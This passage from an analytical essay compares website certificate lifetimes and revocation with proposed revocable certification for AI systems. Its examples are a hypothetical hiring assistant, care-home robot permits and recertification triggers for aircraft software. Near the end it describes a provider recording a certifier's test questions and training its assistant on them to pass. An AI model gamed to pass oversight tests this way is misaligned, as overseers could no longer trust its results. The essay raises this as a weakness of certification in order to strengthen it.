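The table shows how long a stolen key could remain useful if browsers ignored the revocation. The figures are for an owner who discovers the theft at a random point in the certificate's life and immediately switches to a new key.

| Maximum validity | Applies to certificates issued from | Average time left after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Before 15 March 2026 | 199 days |
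| 200 days | 15 March 2026 | 100 days |
| 100 days | 15 March 2027 | 50 days |
| 47 days | 15 March 2029 | 23.5 days |
| 160 hours | January 2026, optional at Let's Encrypt | 80 hours |

Let's Encrypt will shorten its certificates' lifetimes faster than the rules require. It plans to cut the standard lifetime from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 in February 2028 (Let's Encrypt, *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*). It has no plan to make the 160-hour certificates standard, according to McPherrin's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (2026). In July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days.

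Shorter certificates make automation almost essential. Tallis could renew a 398-day certificate by hand once a year, but a 47-day certificate needs renewing about eight times a year. Let's Encrypt suggests renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life. For a 160-hour certificate, that means about 82 renewals a year, with 53 hours to fix the problem if a renewal fails. A weekend-long outage at the issuer could therefore take Tallis's site down.

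One issuer that abstained, TWCA, considered the final step, from 100 days to 47, too drastic. In a statement reproduced in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, it warned that sites unable to automate might give up encryption altogether. APNIC doubts that the change will help much, because attackers can do their damage in minutes and 45 days is nearly as useful to them as 90.

APNIC is probably right about a thief who uses a stolen key the same day, but shorter validity helps more with slower problems, such as a former owner who keeps a certificate after selling a domain. Ma and colleagues estimated that cutting the limit from 398 days to 90 would reduce outsiders' access to valid keys by 75%. Elsewhere, their paper gives a more cautious estimate of 29% to 67% fewer days on which certificates are out of date.

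Renewal does not help if the site keeps using a stolen key. Certificates are public, so the thief can download the new one and use it with the same key.

Renewal also proves only that the certificate holder controls the domain. A fraudster who registers a domain name similar to Tallis's and collects applicants' bank details can pass the check every six days. Tallis itself could renew its website certificate the day after releasing an untested hiring model.

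### AI approvals that depend on current evidence

*AI Deployment Authorisation*, which proposes a revocable permit for high-risk AI, borrows directly from website security. A system would receive five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. It would have to reach a minimum on each, so good records could not make up for poor human control. The result would go in a signed electronic certificate with an expiry date, which a hospital's software could check before using the system. A public log would show revocations, and approval would stop automatically if a score fell below its minimum.

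The paper reports no trial. Its scoring also needs work, because it defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but requires a high score to pass. The scale presumably has to be reversed, or the most dangerous systems would qualify most easily.

The certificate would also contain a cryptographic hash of the evidence, which, according to the paper, should expose fake audits. A hash would reveal changes made to a report after it was filed, but not that the report was false from the start. If an auditor copied invented test results into 200 reports, as Delve's accuser alleges happened with security audits, all 200 could have valid hashes.

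A hospital would also have to decide what its software should do when the public log does not respond. If the software carried on, somebody could hide a revocation by blocking the log. If it stopped, a network fault could shut down a system that sorts emergency patients. Firefox's approach would help, because the hospital could download the full list of revocations in advance.

For robots, Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose permission that narrows when operating data worsen. Each permission would cover one robot, one type of task and one site. In their example, a robot delivers meals in a care home under close supervision. Before it may work more independently, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, follow its fallback routine at least 98% of the time when something goes wrong, and have no unresolved serious incidents.

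If the robot later fails the conditions for keeping its permission, the permission is automatically suspended and the robot automatically drops one level of independence. A minor injury or near miss also triggers automatic suspension, and a serious injury triggers revocation. Robots that keep learning on site have a lower maximum level of independence than those whose software is frozen or changes only through tested releases.

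The example is hypothetical, and Eide and Holt state that nobody has validated the thresholds with real data. The limit of one intervention in 400 hours is also too low to measure a rate well. If interventions happen independently at a constant rate, a robot that needs help twice as often as the limit allows still has a 41% chance of passing, and a robot exactly at the limit has a 26% chance of failing. A care home that wanted to keep its robot might also skew the result by discouraging staff from stepping in.

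### A 30% shift as a trigger for recertification

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, propose numerical triggers for aircraft software. Their case study, Air Sight, identifies military and civilian vehicles from surveillance aircraft. It would need recertification if:

- its accuracy fell below a set threshold
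- the data or the model's architecture changed by more than 30%
- the aircraft took on a new type of mission
- the rules for handling uncertain results changed.

This is the only one of the three proposals with a reported test. The researchers added random noise to the validation images and ran the detector again. It achieved 79% precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and 75% recall (the share of vehicles it found). The drift in its predictions stayed below 30%, so they concluded that the detector did not need recertification.

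That result shows that the trigger stayed off when performance had fallen only slightly. To find out whether it comes on when it should, the researchers would also have needed to test changes that made the detector unsafe, such as vehicles it had never seen. They did not cover systems that keep learning in use. The triggers also depend on Air Sight's monitoring after certification, which the researchers themselves scored 55 out of 100.

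A 30% threshold can also be a poor guide to whether a shift matters. Suppose Tallis measures a shift by the share of applications that would have to move to another category to turn the old mix into the new one. If the share of applications in Polish rises from 5% to 15% and the share in English falls to match, the shift is 10%. Tallis would not need recertification, even if its model ranked Polish applications badly and now received three times as many. But if 40% of applicants switched from applying in the morning to applying in the evening, Tallis would need recertification over a change that probably did not matter.

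A better trigger would combine the size of the shift with errors in each important group. Somebody would still have to choose the groups, and Tallis might not know which applicants it had ranked wrongly until months after they were rejected.

### How far the comparison with websites holds

The domain check works well because the test is almost the same as the requirement. Someone who can publish the issuer's random number at the right address does control that part of the site, at least at that moment. A test of Tallis's assistant, however, covers only some of the questions that applicants might ask. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval for the most capable AI models, lists among its main challenges writing requirements that developers can show they have met and designing experiments that reliably show this.

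Many requirements also need human judgement. Software could check whether a closing date is correct, but a person would still have to judge whether an answer about disability was fair. If a certifier had people grade 300 of the assistant's answers every week, at two minutes each, the work would take 520 hours a year, compared with 40 hours if they did so every quarter.

An AI certifier could check some things more often than others, as website certificate issuers do. By 2029 an issuer will be able to reuse a check of domain control for at most 10 days, but can reuse other checks, such as those on the organisation's identity, for up to 398 days. Similarly, people could review Tallis's test design and human oversight once a year, while software checked each week that Tallis was using an approved model and that its latest results were within the limits. Weekly checks would detect faults sooner,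 but only faults that the tests cover.

Automatic lapses would sometimes take certificates away from sound products. A sound product with a 1% chance of failing each weekly test by bad luck has a 41% chance of losing its certificate at least once in a year. Requiring two failures in a row would cut this to about 0.5%, if the failures are independent, but a faulty product would keep its certificate for another week.

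A provider can also tune its product to the test. If Tallis hosts the assistant, it can record the certifier's questions and train the assistant to answer them. A certifier that used 200 new questions each week would run through a stock of 10,000 in 50 weeks. *AI Deployment Authorisation* acknowledges the danger and proposes requiring a minimum on several scores, with evidence for each, and letting regulators raise the minimums. None of these would help much once Tallis had the questions, because it could meet a higher minimum on the same test. The certifier would have to keep writing new questions and compare the test results with complaints from real applicants.

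An expired website certificate has an effect because the browser checks the date on every visit and warns the user. Buyers of AI would need a similar check, such as software at the supermarket that stops sending applications to Tallis when its certificate lapses.
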